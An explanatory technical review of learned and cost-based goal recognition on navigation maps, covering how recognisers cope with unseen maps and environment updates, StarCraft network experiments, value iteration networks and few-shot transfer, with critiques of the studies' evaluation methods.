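# Learned goal recognition on unseen maps and after environment updates

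## What goal recognition is, and what can change in an environment

Goal recognition is the task of inferring, from part of an agent's behaviour, which of several candidate goals the agent is pursuing. The agent may be a person walking through a building, a video game player or a program. The system that infers the goal is called a recogniser. Researchers have proposed recognisers for airport surveillance, smart homes, strategy games, network intrusion detection and robots that help people with motor disabilities.

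Every recogniser depends on some knowledge of the environment in which the agent acts. Either a person writes this knowledge down as a model, or a neural network learns it from examples. Most research assumes that the environment stays the same, but real environments often change, as when a corridor closes or a studio releases a new version of a game. Whether a recogniser still works after such a change, or on a map it hasn't seen before, depends on what changed and on what the recogniser receives as input.

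Masters and Sardina (2019), in *Cost-Based Goal Recognition in Navigational Domains*, define the problem for movement on a map. Their definition includes the map, a set of possible destinations, a starting point, a sequence of places where the agent was observed, and a prior probability for each destination. The map is a network of locations with a cost for each step from one location to the next. The observations may have gaps, and the priors are how likely each destination was before anyone saw the agent move. The answer is a probability for each destination, given the start and the observations. Elhadad, Morrissey and Mirsky (2026), in *General Dynamic Goal Recognition using Goal-Conditioned and Meta Reinforcement Learning*, define the problem more generally, as a domain, a set of goals and a sequence of observations. Their domain consists of the possible states, the available actions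 and the probability that an action leads from one state to another, so it covers a robot arm as well as a maze.

Some recognisers return goals rather than probabilities. *Planning Landmark Based Goal Recognition Revisited* (Wilken, Cohausz and colleagues, 2023) defines the answer as the set of goals tied for most likely, while Elhadad and colleagues ask for the single goal that best explains the observations. The choice affects reported accuracy, because some researchers count a tie for first place as a success if it includes the right goal. *Cost-Based Goal Recognition Meets Deep Learning* (Maynard, Duhamel and Kabanza, 2019) instead picks one of the tied goals at random, which lowers the scores.

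Goal recognition is also narrower than plan recognition, which predicts how the agent will get to its goal. Masters and Sardina give the example of a traveller from Melbourne, bound for either Sydney or Adelaide, who is seen at Lakes Entrance, on the coast east of Melbourne. A goal recogniser can correctly identify Sydney as the destination but get the next town wrong, because it assumes the traveller will take the most efficient route from there, and the traveller may prefer the scenic one.

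### Training on paths, or computing costs

One way to build a recogniser is to train a neural network on paths labelled with the goal each one reached. Training adjusts the network's parameters to reduce its errors on those paths. The trained network then takes a new, unfinished path and outputs a probability for each goal. Nobody has to write down the rules of the environment or assume that the agent takes sensible routes. Maynard and colleagues, who tried this on maps from the game StarCraft, point out that people usually take the same road even when another is just as good, and a network can learn such habits from data.

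The habits belong to the places in the data, though. Duhamel, Maynard and Kabanza (2020), in *Imagination-Augmented Deep Learning for Goal Recognition*, remark that earlier networks had learned and worked in single environments, and that it is unrealistic to expect them to generalise to several. (A related approach learns a policy for each goal, a rule that says how likely each action is in each state, and compares the observed actions with each policy.)

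The other main way starts from a model of the environment. Traditionally, the recogniser compared observations with a library of hand-written plans. In 2009 and 2010, Miquel Ramírez and Hector Geffner replaced the library with a planner, a program that computes a sequence of actions reaching a given goal. They assumed that agents behave more or less rationally, so a goal is more probable if the agent's steps so far fit an efficient plan for reaching it. For each goal, their 2010 method compares the most efficient plan that includes the observed steps with the most efficient plan that does not. That takes two planning runs per goal. The second is difficult on a map because ordinary path-finding programs have no built-in way to search for a route that misses at least one observed place.

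Masters and Sardina simplified the comparison twice. First they replaced the cheapest path that misses an observation with the cheapest path of any kind. They proved that the two cost the same unless every cheapest path to the goal runs through all the observed places, which is rare on open grids. Then they used the fact that the stretch already walked costs the same whichever goal the agent has in mind. When one compares goals, that stretch cancels. What remains is:

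difference = cost from the current position to the goal − cost from the start to the goal

A negative difference means that the agent has come closer to the goal since it set out, and a positive one that it has moved away. The likelihood of the goal is then:

likelihood = 1 / (1 + exp(β × difference))

Dividing each likelihood by the sum over all candidate goals gives probabilities. If the goals have unequal priors, one multiplies each likelihood by its goal's prior before summing and dividing. The positive constant β represents how closely the observer expects the agent to follow near-optimal routes. As β approaches zero, the probabilities even out.

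The route taken so far therefore has no effect on the ranking. A passenger who has wandered around the airport buying coffee and a newspaper gets the same ranking of boarding gates as one who walked straight to the same spot. Masters and Sardina acknowledge this limitation, since the gate ahead should arguably get a higher probability when the passenger has walked straight towards it.

Their result also requires a static, deterministic environment, a known starting point and observations that reveal everything relevant about the current state. They illustrate what goes wrong otherwise with an example of a kitchen that has only one glass. An agent drops and breaks the glass, then takes a carton of milk from the fridge. A recogniser that uses only the last observation rates a glass of milk as highly as a cup of tea with milk. The agent's own action has changed the environment and made the first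 goal impossible, but the last observation does not show this.

### The same four steps on two maps

Suppose a corridor leads from the start to goal A, ten steps away. Two steps in, a side passage branches off and reaches goal B after eight more steps, so B is also ten steps from the start. The agent walks four steps down the corridor, past the side passage. A is now six steps away, but B is still ten, because the agent would have to go back two steps and then walk eight.

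With β = 1, the difference of −4 for A gives a likelihood of about 0.98, and the difference of 0 for B gives 0.5. If the priors are equal, dividing each likelihood by their sum gives a probability of about 0.66 for A and 0.34 for B.

Now a wall closes the corridor just ahead of the agent. A 12-step detour still leads from the start to A, but the agent must first walk back four steps to the start, so A is 16 steps from its current position. The difference for A is now +4, and its likelihood is about 0.02. Nothing has changed for B. The probability is now about 0.03 for A and 0.97 for B.

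The four observed steps are identical on both maps, so a recogniser that receives those steps and no map must return the same answer for both. If the agent is heading for A on the old map and for B on the new one, the recogniser is wrong about one of them. More training on paths from the old map cannot fix this. The recogniser needs information about the wall, either in its input or through example paths from the new map.

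The ranking of the goals is more robust here than the exact probabilities. If the calculation includes the cost of the four steps already walked, A gets 0.97 on the old map and 0.02 on the new one. With the shorter formula and β = 0.1, the value that Masters and Sardina used in their automated tests, A gets 0.54 and then 0.45. Both formulas rank the same goal first on each map, but a reader who took the probabilities as degrees of confidence would draw quite different conclusions from the two formulas.

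Even with an up-to-date map, a cost-based recogniser can be confidently wrong about an agent whose map is old. Maynard and colleagues describe the assumption of rationality as people tending to act optimally to the best of their knowledge, so the relevant costs are the ones the agent believes in. If the agent does not know about the wall, its four steps are as rational as before, and A keeps its probability of 0.66 until the agent sees the wall. An observer who gives the agent an even chance of knowing would average the two likelihoods for A, 0.98 and 0.02, and find A and B equally probable.

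### What can change

The layout of a map is the arrangement of its walls and free space together with the start and goal positions. A moved wall is a change of layout, and so is a moved goal, but much else can change besides. Su, Polyvyanyy and colleagues (2022), in *GRACE*, present a program that generates altered environments for testing recognisers. It can alter the initial state, the available actions, the candidate goals and the objects. With walls, costs and the agent's own habits added, the possibilities look like this:

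- Walls and free space. A closed corridor alters the costs between some pairs of places and leaves others alone. A cost-based recogniser needs fresh costs for the new map. A network trained on the old map has no sign of the change unless the map is part of its input.
- The start and the goals. In the cost formula these are inputs, so the planner simply runs again. A trained network may have a more basic problem. If its output is a row of five probabilities, one for each of five fixed goals, it has no place for a sixth.
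- The cost or effect of an action. The walls can stay put while the best route changes. Masters and Sardina describe a car that sets off with 10 litres of petrol when one of its two possible goals requires 12. The sensible route to that goal runs past a petrol station, and an observer who sees only positions on the map has no way to know it.
- The set of objects and actions. A new tool or a removed move can break the input format of a network along with its knowledge, since a network that reserves one input position for each known action has none for a new one. Even Elhadad and colleagues, who set out to handle changing domains, assume in their experiments that the old and new environments share the same states and actions.
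- The behaviour of the observed agent. The environment may be exactly as before while a different sort of person moves through it. Masters and Sardina, in *Goal Recognition for Rational and Irrational Agents*, report that cost-based recognisers give counter-intuitive results when the agent is only slightly irrational. A network trained on one group's habits faces a similar risk with another group.

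A small change to an environment can reverse which goal an action points to. Su and colleagues used an 11-by-11 grid on which a robot must collect keys to unlock the cells around its goals. At first, the keys for the first goal were in Room 1 and those for the second were in Room 2. Their recogniser used process mining, which builds a model of a process from records of past runs, and it learned that a visit to Room 1 points to the first goal. Then they swapped the keys between the rooms. The recogniser was highly accurate on ten problems from before the swap and did poorly on ten from after it. Adding a picture of the walls to its input would have made no difference, because no wall had moved.

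Changes also differ in their timing, which Su and colleagues describe using five patterns from the study of business processes. A sudden change replaces the old environment for good. In a gradual change, the two environments alternate, with the new one appearing more and more often until the old one disappears. An incremental change passes through intermediate versions. Two environments may also keep alternating, or an unusual one may appear once and not return. Discarding everything learned from the old environment is reasonable after a sudden change but wasteful if that environment will return. *Adaptive goal recognition using process mining techniques*, an evaluation with an extended version of the GRACE program, found a trade-off between accuracy over time and the effort of adapting. A few well-planned adaptations could keep performance consistently high.

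### Three tests for a learned recogniser

Elhadad and colleagues sort recognition problems by how much changes from one problem to the next. At the lowest level only the observations change, at the next the goals change as well, and at the highest the domain changes too. They note that recent trained recognisers mostly learn a predefined set of goals in a single environment and have to learn from scratch when either changes. For maps, an accuracy figure might come from any of three tests, and it helps to separate them.

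The easiest test uses new paths on a training map. The walls are the same, and often the goals are too, so a network can do well by memorizing which routes lead where. This test is fair if the network will be used in a building that never changes.

A held-out map is one with no paths in the training data. Memorizing particular corridors doesn't help there, so the network needs to have learned something more general about how walls shape routes. To test this, researchers have to split their data by map. If they pool the paths from twenty maps and set aside a random fifth, almost all the test paths will come from maps that were also used in training. Duhamel and colleagues separated the maps, training on one set of configurations of obstacles, starts and goals and testing on new ones.

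The third test updates a training map, as happens when a building or game changes while the recogniser is in use. The difficulty differs from that of a held-out map because most of what the network learned about the map is still true. For example, if a new wall alters the best route for one path in ten, a recogniser that is right 90% of the time on the unaffected paths and 20% of the time on the affected ones scores 83% overall. An average over the whole updated map can therefore suggest a mild loss when the recogniser has nearly stopped working on the affected paths, so those paths need a separate score.

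Tests on a held-out or updated map also differ in how much help the recogniser gets. Researchers may use it zero-shot, with no further training, or allow few-shot adaptation, further training on a handful of examples from the new map. In either case, they may supply the new map as input or withhold it. A network that scores 70% zero-shot with the new map as input has solved a different problem from one that scores 70% after further training without that input.

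### Two meanings of partial observation

Recognisers usually work from an incomplete path, and papers report how much of the path is observed as a percentage. That x% can be either the first x% of the path or a sample of x% of its steps, drawn from the whole path and possibly including its end. Masters and Sardina test both, at 20%, 50% and 80%, and call them "prefix" and "random". Maynard and colleagues use prefixes and note that many earlier papers instead removed observations from across the whole sequence. They consider prefixes more realistic because a recogniser running in real time can use only past observations. Wilken and colleagues call this setting online goal recognition, in which observations arrive one at a time and each creates a new recognition problem.

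The difference in difficulty is large. If 20 steps are drawn at random from a path of 100, the last one drawn is on average step 96. With 10 steps drawn, it is step 92. Since the cost formula ranks goals by the last observed position alone, a random 20% sample gives it about as much useful information as the first 96% of the path.

Close to a goal, the ranking is nearly always right. Masters and Sardina derive a radius around each goal within which that goal is certain to rank first, given equal priors. For two goals, A's radius is half of (cost from A to B + cost from the start to A − cost from the start to B). On the old map of the corridor example, A and B are 16 steps apart, so the radius is (16 + 10 − 10) / 2 = 8. The side passage to B is 8 steps from A, so A leads once the agent has passed it. With more than two goals, A's radius is the smallest of those calculated against each rival.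 The radius is zero when the lowest-cost path from the start to another goal runs through A, as with two stations on the same railway line, and the two goals then tie even when the agent reaches A.

A trained network benefits from late observations in much the same way. If the last observed position is right beside one of the goals, the network can pick the nearest goal and be correct without accounting for the walls in between. High accuracy on such samples is therefore weak evidence that a recogniser can handle a new layout. Accuracy on the first quarter or half of the path is a harder and more informative test. Elhadad and colleagues' definition allows both consecutive and scattered observations, so results at "10% observability" are comparable with results on the first 10% of a path only if the observed steps came from the beginning.

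## One map or many: convolutional networks on StarCraft maps

In 2019, Maynard and colleagues systematically compared cost-based recognisers with neural networks that work directly from raw observations. They knew of no earlier systematic comparison, and expected the cost-based recogniser to perform better. They took 20 maps from the strategy game StarCraft, shrank each to a grid of 64 by 64 cells, and placed one starting point and five candidate goals on each. The agent moved one cell at a time, up, down, left or right.

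The paths came from a modified version of A*, a standard path-finding program, rather than from human players. A* repeatedly extends the route that looks shortest, based on the distance so far plus an estimate of the distance remaining. Normally the estimate never exceeds the true remaining distance, which guarantees a shortest path. Maynard and colleagues raised the estimate at random so that the agent would sometimes take a slightly longer route, as a person might. According to *L’apprentissage profond, une puissante alternative pour la reconnaissance d’intention* (Duhamel, 2020), a master's thesis that reprints the paper, the program added 10 to its estimate one time in five. The researchers used the first 25%, 50% and 75% of each path, as well as the full path, in both training and testing.

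### Four networks and a cost-based recogniser

Three of the four networks each worked on a single map. The simplest was a fully connected network, in which every unit takes input from every unit in the previous layer. It received the coordinates of up to ten positions from the path. The second was an LSTM, a network that processes a sequence one item at a time, and it received the same coordinates.

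The third was a convolutional network that took a picture of the map as input. The picture had four channels, marking the start, the candidate goals, the observed cells and the remaining walkable cells. A convolutional layer slides a small filter across the picture and computes a number at each position from the cells under the filter. This network had eight layers, each with ten filters covering 3 by 3 cells. All the results then fed into five output units, one for each goal.

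Maynard and colleagues trained the all-maps network on every map. It began with the same eight convolutional layers, but they replaced the five output units with one more 3-by-3 filter, which produced a probability for each of the grid's 4,096 cells.

The cost-based recogniser used the short formula that compares the costs from the start and from the current position, with β = 1 and equal priors. A* had computed the costs for each map in advance. The researchers give rough average times for all of these, along with the older method of Ramírez and Geffner, which calls a planner for every prediction:

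| Recogniser | Preparation | Each prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected network, one map | 10 seconds | 10 microseconds |
| LSTM, one map | 30 seconds | 4 milliseconds |
| Convolutional network, one map | 10 seconds | 4 milliseconds |
| Convolutional network, all maps | 20 minutes | 4 milliseconds |
| Short cost formula, stored costs | 7 seconds | 10 microseconds |
| Ramírez and Geffner's method | none | 1 second |

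The single-map convolutional network was the most accurate. The fully connected network also beat the cost-based recogniser, and the LSTM did well too. Maynard and colleagues plot the accuracies, averaged over ten maps, but don't print the numbers. The all-maps network did badly. On the early parts of paths, its accuracy was around 20%, the same as random guessing among five goals. It could match a complete path to its goal, but the agent had already reached the goal by then.

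The preparation times for the single-map networks and the stored costs look similar, but they leave out most of the work, which is collecting example paths. Each single-map network needed 100 paths from its map, all with known goals, while the cost formula needed only the map. If a wall moves, the cost-based recogniser is ready again after about seven seconds of computing, but a single-map network can't be retrained until somebody has collected new paths. Maynard and colleagues hoped that the all-maps network, after its 20 minutes of training, would need no new paths or further training for any new map.

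### Learned route habits

A network trained for ten seconds beat a formula built on exact path costs, and Maynard and colleagues suspect this happened because their path generator was too regular. On an open grid there are usually many shortest paths between two points. To a goal ten cells east and ten cells north, for example, there are 184,756. A* returns only one of them, and despite the added noise it kept returning similar routes to the same goal, which the networks learned.

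For example, suppose goal A is ten cells east and ten north of the start, and goal B is ten east and ten south. An agent that has walked five steps due east is on a shortest path to both. The cost formula gives each goal 0.5, so a random choice between them will be right half the time. Suppose also that the generator always goes east first on the way to A and south first on the way to B. A network trained on these paths can identify A from the first step. The formula's output is correct given the costs, which are the same for both goals, but the network has also learned the agent's habits.

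Maynard and colleagues consider this an advantage, since people have such habits too. They also argue that reducing a path to its costs discards information. Both points seem right for a building with regular visitors. But this experiment cannot show how large the benefit would be, because the data came from one path-finding program, and people's habits may be weaker than the program's or vary between people.

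When the convolutional network was trained on a single map, the walls, the start and the five goals were the same in every example, and only the observed cells varied. The network received a picture of the map, but the walls in it didn't help identify the right goal, so the network could do well by learning which cells lie on the way to which goal. It would need training on varied maps to learn how walls affect routes and to make use of the picture when a wall is added.

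The same study compared a fully connected network with Ramírez and Geffner's planner-based method on four problems that involve no map: network intrusion, cooking in a smart kitchen, stacking lettered blocks into words, and delivering packages. Training the network on 1,000 to 3,000 examples per problem took about a minute, and each prediction then took about a millisecond. The planner-based method took minutes and sometimes hours. The network was more accurate almost every time, and Maynard and colleagues again attributed this to regularities in the generated sequences, a weakness of benchmarks that rely on a single planner.

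### Why the all-maps network guessed

The all-maps network's training examples included varied walls, so its failure probably has a more basic cause, which can be inferred from its layers.

A row of five outputs cannot serve several maps, because each output unit stands for a particular place on one map, and the goal with the same number on another map is unrelated to it. Maynard and colleagues therefore replaced the row with a grid of probabilities, which allows any number of goals in any position. This change also removed the only layer that combined information from the whole map, since each of the five output units in the single-map network had drawn on every cell at once. In the all-maps network, information could travel only through the 3-by-3 filters.

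One 3-by-3 filter carries information one cell in each direction. Nine layers carry it nine cells. The score for any cell therefore depends on a window of 19 by 19 cells centred on it, or about 9% of the map. This calculation assumes that the network had no pooling, an operation that merges neighbouring cells and so widens the window. The diagram in Duhamel's thesis shows a 64-by-64 input, a 64-by-64 output and no pooling in between. (The network that Duhamel and colleagues built for their follow-up does have optional pooling on maps of this size.)

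Suppose an agent walks 60 cells due east to its goal. It is 45 cells away after 25% of the path, 30 after 50%, and 15 after 75%, all outside the window around the goal. The observed path enters that window only in the last nine steps, after 85% of the walk. Until then, the score for the goal's cell would be the same if the agent had walked in the opposite direction. The last step of the network converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one, which does not change which goal ranks first.

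This also explains why the accuracy was about 20% rather than far lower. The input includes markers for the candidate goals, and each goal's marker is inside its window. The network can easily learn to put its probability on the five marked cells and ignore the other 4,091. To choose among the five, it would need to relate them to the path, and early on it usually can't. On a complete path, the observed cells run right up to one of the goals, so choosing the goal that touches the path would be enough and would require no knowledge of walls.

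Maynard and colleagues don't offer this explanation, and the window may not be the only cause. Some early paths do come within range of a goal, either because the goal is close to the start or because the path passes it on the other side of a wall. The all-maps network was also much smaller, which may have hurt its performance on those paths. Its layer sizes imply about 6,800 adjustable weights, against more than 200,000 for the single-map version if the convolutional layers preserve the size of the map. But neither more training nor more filters per layer would have widened the window. One could test the explanation by separately scoring the paths that had come within nine cells of their goal, but the paper reports only averages.

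### What the test measured

Maynard and colleagues trained and tested the all-maps network on the same maps, setting aside 20% of their data for testing. The network's 20% result therefore shows that it failed on even the easiest kind of test, new paths on training maps. The paper reports no results for held-out maps or for training maps with a moved wall, so the 20% is not evidence that networks fail on unfamiliar maps.

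The high scores of the single-map networks also call for caution. If the 100 paths per map include the test paths, each map had only 20 test paths, about four per goal. All the paths started from the same point, and the same program generated them along similar routes, so many test paths must have closely resembled a training path. Maynard and colleagues also do not say whether they divided the data before or after cutting the paths. If they cut first, a network could have been trained on the first half of a path and tested on the first quarter of the same path. The ranking of the methods may well hold under a stricter split, but the single-map scores are best read as measuring how well a network can memorize five routes.

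### The proposed remedy: value iteration networks

Maynard and colleagues thought more specialised networks could significantly improve the all-maps result, and suggested visual relational reasoning and value iteration networks. Value iteration networks directly address the limited window.

Value iteration is an old planning method that gives every cell a number, its value, which is higher the better the cell is as a place from which to reach the goal. All values start at zero, and the method then updates every cell again and again by the same rule:

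new value of a cell = the highest, over all possible moves, of (reward for the move + γ × expected value of the next cell)

The discount factor γ is slightly below one. Suppose reaching the goal earns a reward of 1, other moves earn nothing, and γ is 0.9. After the first round, the cell next to the goal has the value 1. After the second, the cell behind it has 0.9, and after the third, the next one has 0.81. A cell 45 steps away stays at zero until round 45. Once the values have spread over the whole map, an agent can reach the goal by always moving to the neighbouring cell with the highest value. Values spread only along walkable routes, so a cell that is close to the goal but behind a long wall correctly gets a low value.

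Tamar, Wu and colleagues (2016), in *Value Iteration Networks*, noticed that on a grid, each round of value iteration has the same form as a convolutional layer. One filter per move combines the rewards and values of neighbouring cells, and each cell keeps the highest result. Their network repeats this layer many times with the same filter weights, which extends its reach without adding weights to learn. Before the repeated layer, an ordinary convolutional network converts a picture of the map into a reward for each cell. Trained on demonstrations of shortest paths, the whole network learned to give obstacles a strongly negative reward, the goal a positive one, and all other cells a slightly negative one. Because the move filters are the same everywhere on the map and don't encode walls, a new wall needs no new filters as long as the first part of the network recognises it in the picture.

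The designers chose the number of repetitions in proportion to the size of the map, so that information from the goal could reach every cell. In one set of experiments they used 10 repetitions on 8-by-8 maps and 20 on 16-by-16 maps. For the same reason, they gave one of the comparison networks a first filter that spanned the entire image. The all-maps recogniser had nine layers for a map 64 cells wide.

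Unlike Maynard and colleagues, Tamar and colleagues tested on held-out maps, with new obstacles, starts and goals. On 8-by-8 maps, the value iteration network reached the goal without hitting an obstacle 99.6% of the time, compared with 97.9% for an ordinary convolutional network. On 28-by-28 maps, the rates were 97% and 74.2%. A wide window is evidently not enough, since the comparison network with the image-wide filter succeeded only 76.6% of the time, even though its average error on single moves was slightly lower than the value iteration network's. Repeating the same weights also mattered. With separate weights for each repetition, the success rate fell from 99.3% to 95.6% on 16-by-16 maps, and from 98.2% to 91.9% when both versions had only a fifth of the training data.

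According to *Spatial Reasoning and Planning for Deep Embodied Agents* (2024), such a network can plan on a new grid map without further training only if the map looks similar to the training maps and moves have similar local effects. It can therefore handle a moved wall, but may not handle a new kind of terrain or a changed rule of movement. Map size is less of an obstacle than it was. *Value Propagation Networks* (2018) introduced a successor that learned on small maps and worked on much larger unseen ones, and *Scaling Value Iteration Networks to 5000 Layers for Extreme Long-Term Planning* (2024) increased network depth far beyond what a 64-by-64 map would require.

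All of these networks choose moves towards a known goal, whereas a recogniser has to work backwards from the moves. A formula for this already exists. Duhamel's thesis describes the work of Rhinehart and Kitani, who infer the goals of a person filmed from a first-person camera in an apartment:

probability of a goal ∝ prior × exp(value of the current position − value of the start)

Both values are for the goal in question. Duhamel notes that this formula uses the same intuition as the cost formula, with values in place of costs. One could run a value iteration network once for each candidate goal, with only that goal marked on the map, and put the results into this formula.

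Nobody appears to have published a goal recogniser of this kind, though work on related problems comes close, often under other names. *Pedestrian Prediction by Planning using Deep Neural Networks* (2017), which predates the proposal, describes a system that predicts where pedestrians will walk. One network estimates a map of likely destinations from images and positions of the pedestrian, and a convolutional planning network then plans paths to those destinations. The networks are trained together. The system infers destinations in order to predict the path, and it does not choose from a given list of goals.

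The other closely related study gives some reason for doubt. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, used a value iteration network to infer rewards from behaviour on small grid maps. Inferring a reward for every location is similar to picking one goal from a list, but gives a more detailed answer. They first trained the network to imitate how an agent plans, including systematic errors such as short-sightedness or overconfidence. Then they held the network fixed and adjusted the rewards until its planned moves matched the agent's. This could work better than assuming the wrong kind of error, but the gain was much smaller than the accuracy they lost by replacing an exact planner with a network that approximates one.

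Exact costs take about seven seconds to compute on the StarCraft maps. A value iteration network only approximates them, so it would have to compensate by learning something they leave out, such as the observed agent's habits. The network is more clearly useful where nobody has marked the obstacles. Tamar and colleagues also trained theirs on overhead images of Mars, without labels showing which slopes were too steep, and it succeeded on 84.8% of routes. A conventional planner succeeded on 90.3%, but it relied on a separate network trained on labelled obstacles.

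Maynard, Duhamel and Kabanza wrote in 2019 that they were working to improve the all-maps network's results. Their next two papers did not use value iteration. *A Transfer Learning Method for Goal Recognition Exploiting Cross-Domain Spatial Features* (2019) returned to a network trained on one map and examined how few examples it would need to adapt to another.

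## Retraining the last layers with a few examples from the new map

Engineers with few pictures for training an image classifier often start from a network already trained on a large collection. They keep its early layers, which tend to detect edges and simple shapes, and retrain only the last ones for their own task. Duhamel, Maynard and Kabanza tried the same with goal recognition in their 2019 transfer study. They hoped the early layers of a recogniser trained on one map would detect walls, open ground and paths in a way that was useful on any map. They called these reusable parts cross-domain features.

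They used 30 StarCraft maps of 512 by 512 cells, eight times as wide as those in the group's earlier comparison, and placed ten goals at random on each. The network took an image with five channels, one each for the walls, the observed cells, the start, the goals and the remaining walkable cells. The image showed the path but not the order of its steps. The researchers argued that the order adds little because nearby cells on a path are usually also close together in time. Seven convolutional layers, each with sixteen 3-by-3 filters, processed the image, and an output layer of ten units gave a probability for each goal.

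The researchers trained a base network on 16,000 examples from a single configuration (one map with one start and one set of goals). For each of five new configurations, with a different map, start and goals, they copied this network and froze some of its early layers so that further training could not change their weights. They then retrained the remaining layers on a few examples from the new configuration.

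### Two hundred labelled examples

The researchers counted the new examples in shots. One shot is one example for each goal at each of four path lengths: the first 25%, 50% and 75% of the path, and the full path. With ten goals, that makes 40 examples. The results appear as curves without printed numbers, but the researchers describe them:

| Shots | Labelled examples | Accuracy on the new map |
|---|---|---|
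| 0 | 0 | no better than chance (10%) |
| 1 | 40 | poor |
| 4 or 5 | 160 or 200 | almost as good as a network fully trained on that map |
| 10 | 400 | slight overfitting |

The last row is odd, because more examples usually reduce overfitting. The researchers always trained for three passes over the examples, so training with ten shots took about twice as many weight updates as training with five. The extra updates may explain the result.

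Two hundred examples are one eightieth of what the base network received. Fifty paths, five to each goal, provide this many examples if each is cut at all four lengths. The single-map networks in the earlier comparison had 20 paths per goal. But the researchers also used labelled data to choose their settings, checking each combination on 3,200 further examples from every new map. The learning rate, which controls the size of each weight update, mattered a great deal. A rate of 0.01 worked best, while 0.001 changed the weights too little and 1 made training diverge. Someone with only 200 examples would have to assume that these settings suit their map.

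After retraining, the test paths had the same map, start and goals as the 200 examples and came from the same path-finding program, which is the easiest kind of test. If the program kept repeating its routes, as Maynard and colleagues suspected theirs did, a much cruder method might also score well, such as storing the 200 trails and picking the goal of the one that overlaps most with the new path. The study includes neither this baseline nor a fresh network trained on the same 200 examples. The results therefore show that 200 examples can be enough on a new map, but not how much the base network contributed.

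### Why zero-shot accuracy was at chance

The format of the base network's answers could by itself produce the 10% zero-shot accuracy, even if the network had learned something useful for another map.

All ten goals share one input channel, so they appear in the picture as ten identical dots, but the network's output has a numbered unit for each goal. If an agent on a new map is heading for the dot in the north-east corner, whether that dot is goal 3 or goal 8 depends on how the researchers numbered the goals, which the picture doesn't show. Swapping the two numbers would leave the picture and the network's output unchanged but make a correct answer wrong. With random numbering, each unit has a one-in-ten chance of standing for the right goal, so even a network that always identified the dot the agent was heading for would average 10% accuracy.

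A numbering rule based on position, such as west to east, would avoid this problem because a network could learn it. The study describes no such rule, and a network trained on a single configuration could hardly have learned one.

In few-shot image classification, researchers deliberately assign classes to output units at random for each task. Otherwise, *Meta-Learning without Memorization* (2019) explains, a single network could solve all the training tasks while ignoring the examples. In an illustration from *Rapid Learning or Feature Reuse?* (Raghu, Raghu and colleagues, 2019), the five output units stand for dog, cat, frog, cupcake and phone in one task, and for airplane, frog, boat, car and pumpkin in another. So the last layer has to change for each task, however good the earlier layers are.

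The base network probably also lacked transferable knowledge. Like the earlier single-map networks, it could ignore the walls and memorize routes, and its structure would have encouraged this. The study mentions no step that shrinks the picture, and without one, each value in the seventh layer depends on a window of only 15 by 15 cells. Only the output layer, with a separate weight for each filter at each cell, could connect a trail to a goal hundreds of cells away. It could learn that a trail through a certain spot points to goal 7, but that association is useless on another map. Either cause is enough to explain the 10%.

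### Separating the numbering from the map

To separate the effect of relabelling from that of learning a new map, one could return to the base map, change only the goal numbers, and retrain the network with one to ten shots, as on a new map. The network would retain what it had learned about the map, but its accuracy before retraining would collapse, since a random renumbering leaves on average one goal in ten with its old number. If it needed four or five shots to recover, relabelling alone could account for the 200 examples in the original study. If one shot were enough, the other four were presumably needed to learn the new map.

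Another experiment is to run the base network, without retraining, on paths from a new map and check whether paths to the same goal get the same output unit, even if it is the wrong one. Half of the labelled paths are used to find the best one-to-one match between units and goals, and the other half to score that match. Accuracy near 10% would mean that the network's outputs carry no information about the goals on the new map. Much higher accuracy would mean that the network had grouped the paths by goal but assigned the groups to the wrong units. An untrained network should be tested in the same way, because paths to the same goal look alike and might be grouped together even without training.

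A different input or output format would remove the problem. Maynard and colleagues' all-maps network gave a probability for each grid cell, so its goals needed no numbers. In their 2020 follow-up, Duhamel and colleagues kept the numbered output but gave each goal its own input channel, so the input shows which dot is goal 3.

Training the base network on more maps with arbitrary goal numbers could do harm. Raghu and colleagues trained an image network on many tasks at once without a separate output layer for each task. They then used its features to sort new images into five classes, with five labelled examples of each. Accuracy was 34.2%, compared with 43.2% for an untrained network with random weights. Changing the goal numbers during training can help if the network also receives labelled examples from each task and adapts to them. In *Meta-Learning Requires Meta-Augmentation* (2020),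 shuffling the order of the classes within training tasks raised accuracy from 30% to 43%.

### The evidence for cross-domain features

To check their idea, Duhamel, Maynard and Kabanza displayed the network's activations as images showing what each filter computes at every cell. They saw walls, edges, open ground and observed cells in the first layer, and mainly the trail in the last convolutional layer. Some filters seemed to ignore the trail and respond only to the map. They took this as a sign that the early layers extract features and the last ones recognise the goal.

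The first-layer pictures might look much the same without any training. The input already has separate channels for walls, trail and open ground, so even a filter with random weights will usually produce a picture that shows them. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) reports a similar problem with pictures meant to explain image classifiers. Some methods produced pictures strikingly similar to those from edge detectors, which typically involve no training, and the paper warns that "visual inspection is insufficient" to tell them apart. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) found that automatic interpretability scores for language models were often similar whether or not the model had been trained. They recommend routine comparisons with random networks.

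The freezing experiment is better evidence. With five shots, accuracy was poor when the researchers froze none or only one of the seven convolutional layers. It also suffered when they froze five or six, so the best settings lay in between. (They nevertheless froze five layers when they varied the number of shots, so the method may do slightly better than the table suggests.)

They thought the results with few frozen layers were poor because there were too many free weights to train on so few examples. That explanation fails if the picture keeps its full size through every layer. The output layer, which they always retrained, would then have about 42 million weights and the seven convolutional layers fewer than 15,000 in total, so freezing convolutional layers would barely change the number of free weights. A more likely cause is that retraining an early layer changes the input to every later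 one, so a few examples can spoil features that already worked.

Retraining late layers could also work better because the goals have new numbers. In *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts*, Lee, Chen and colleagues (2022) retrained one block of an image classifier at a time after different kinds of change to the data. For corrupted images, retraining the first block worked best. When they reversed the labels, so that class 0 became class 9 and so on, retraining the last layer worked best. A goal recogniser with renumbered goals would need its late layers retrained even if the map had hardly changed.

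The losses with five or six frozen layers are ambiguous too, because late layers can transfer badly without being specific to the base map. In *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?*, Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2014) split 1,000 classes of photographs into two halves and trained an eight-layer network on each. They copied and froze the early layers of one network and trained new later layers on the other half. As a control, they also trained new later layers on the original half. Accuracy fell even in the control when they froze the first four or five layers, because neighbouring layers had adapted to each other and the new layers could not recover that fit. Duhamel, Maynard and Kabanza changed their network to make its layers less dependent on each other, but they ran no such control.

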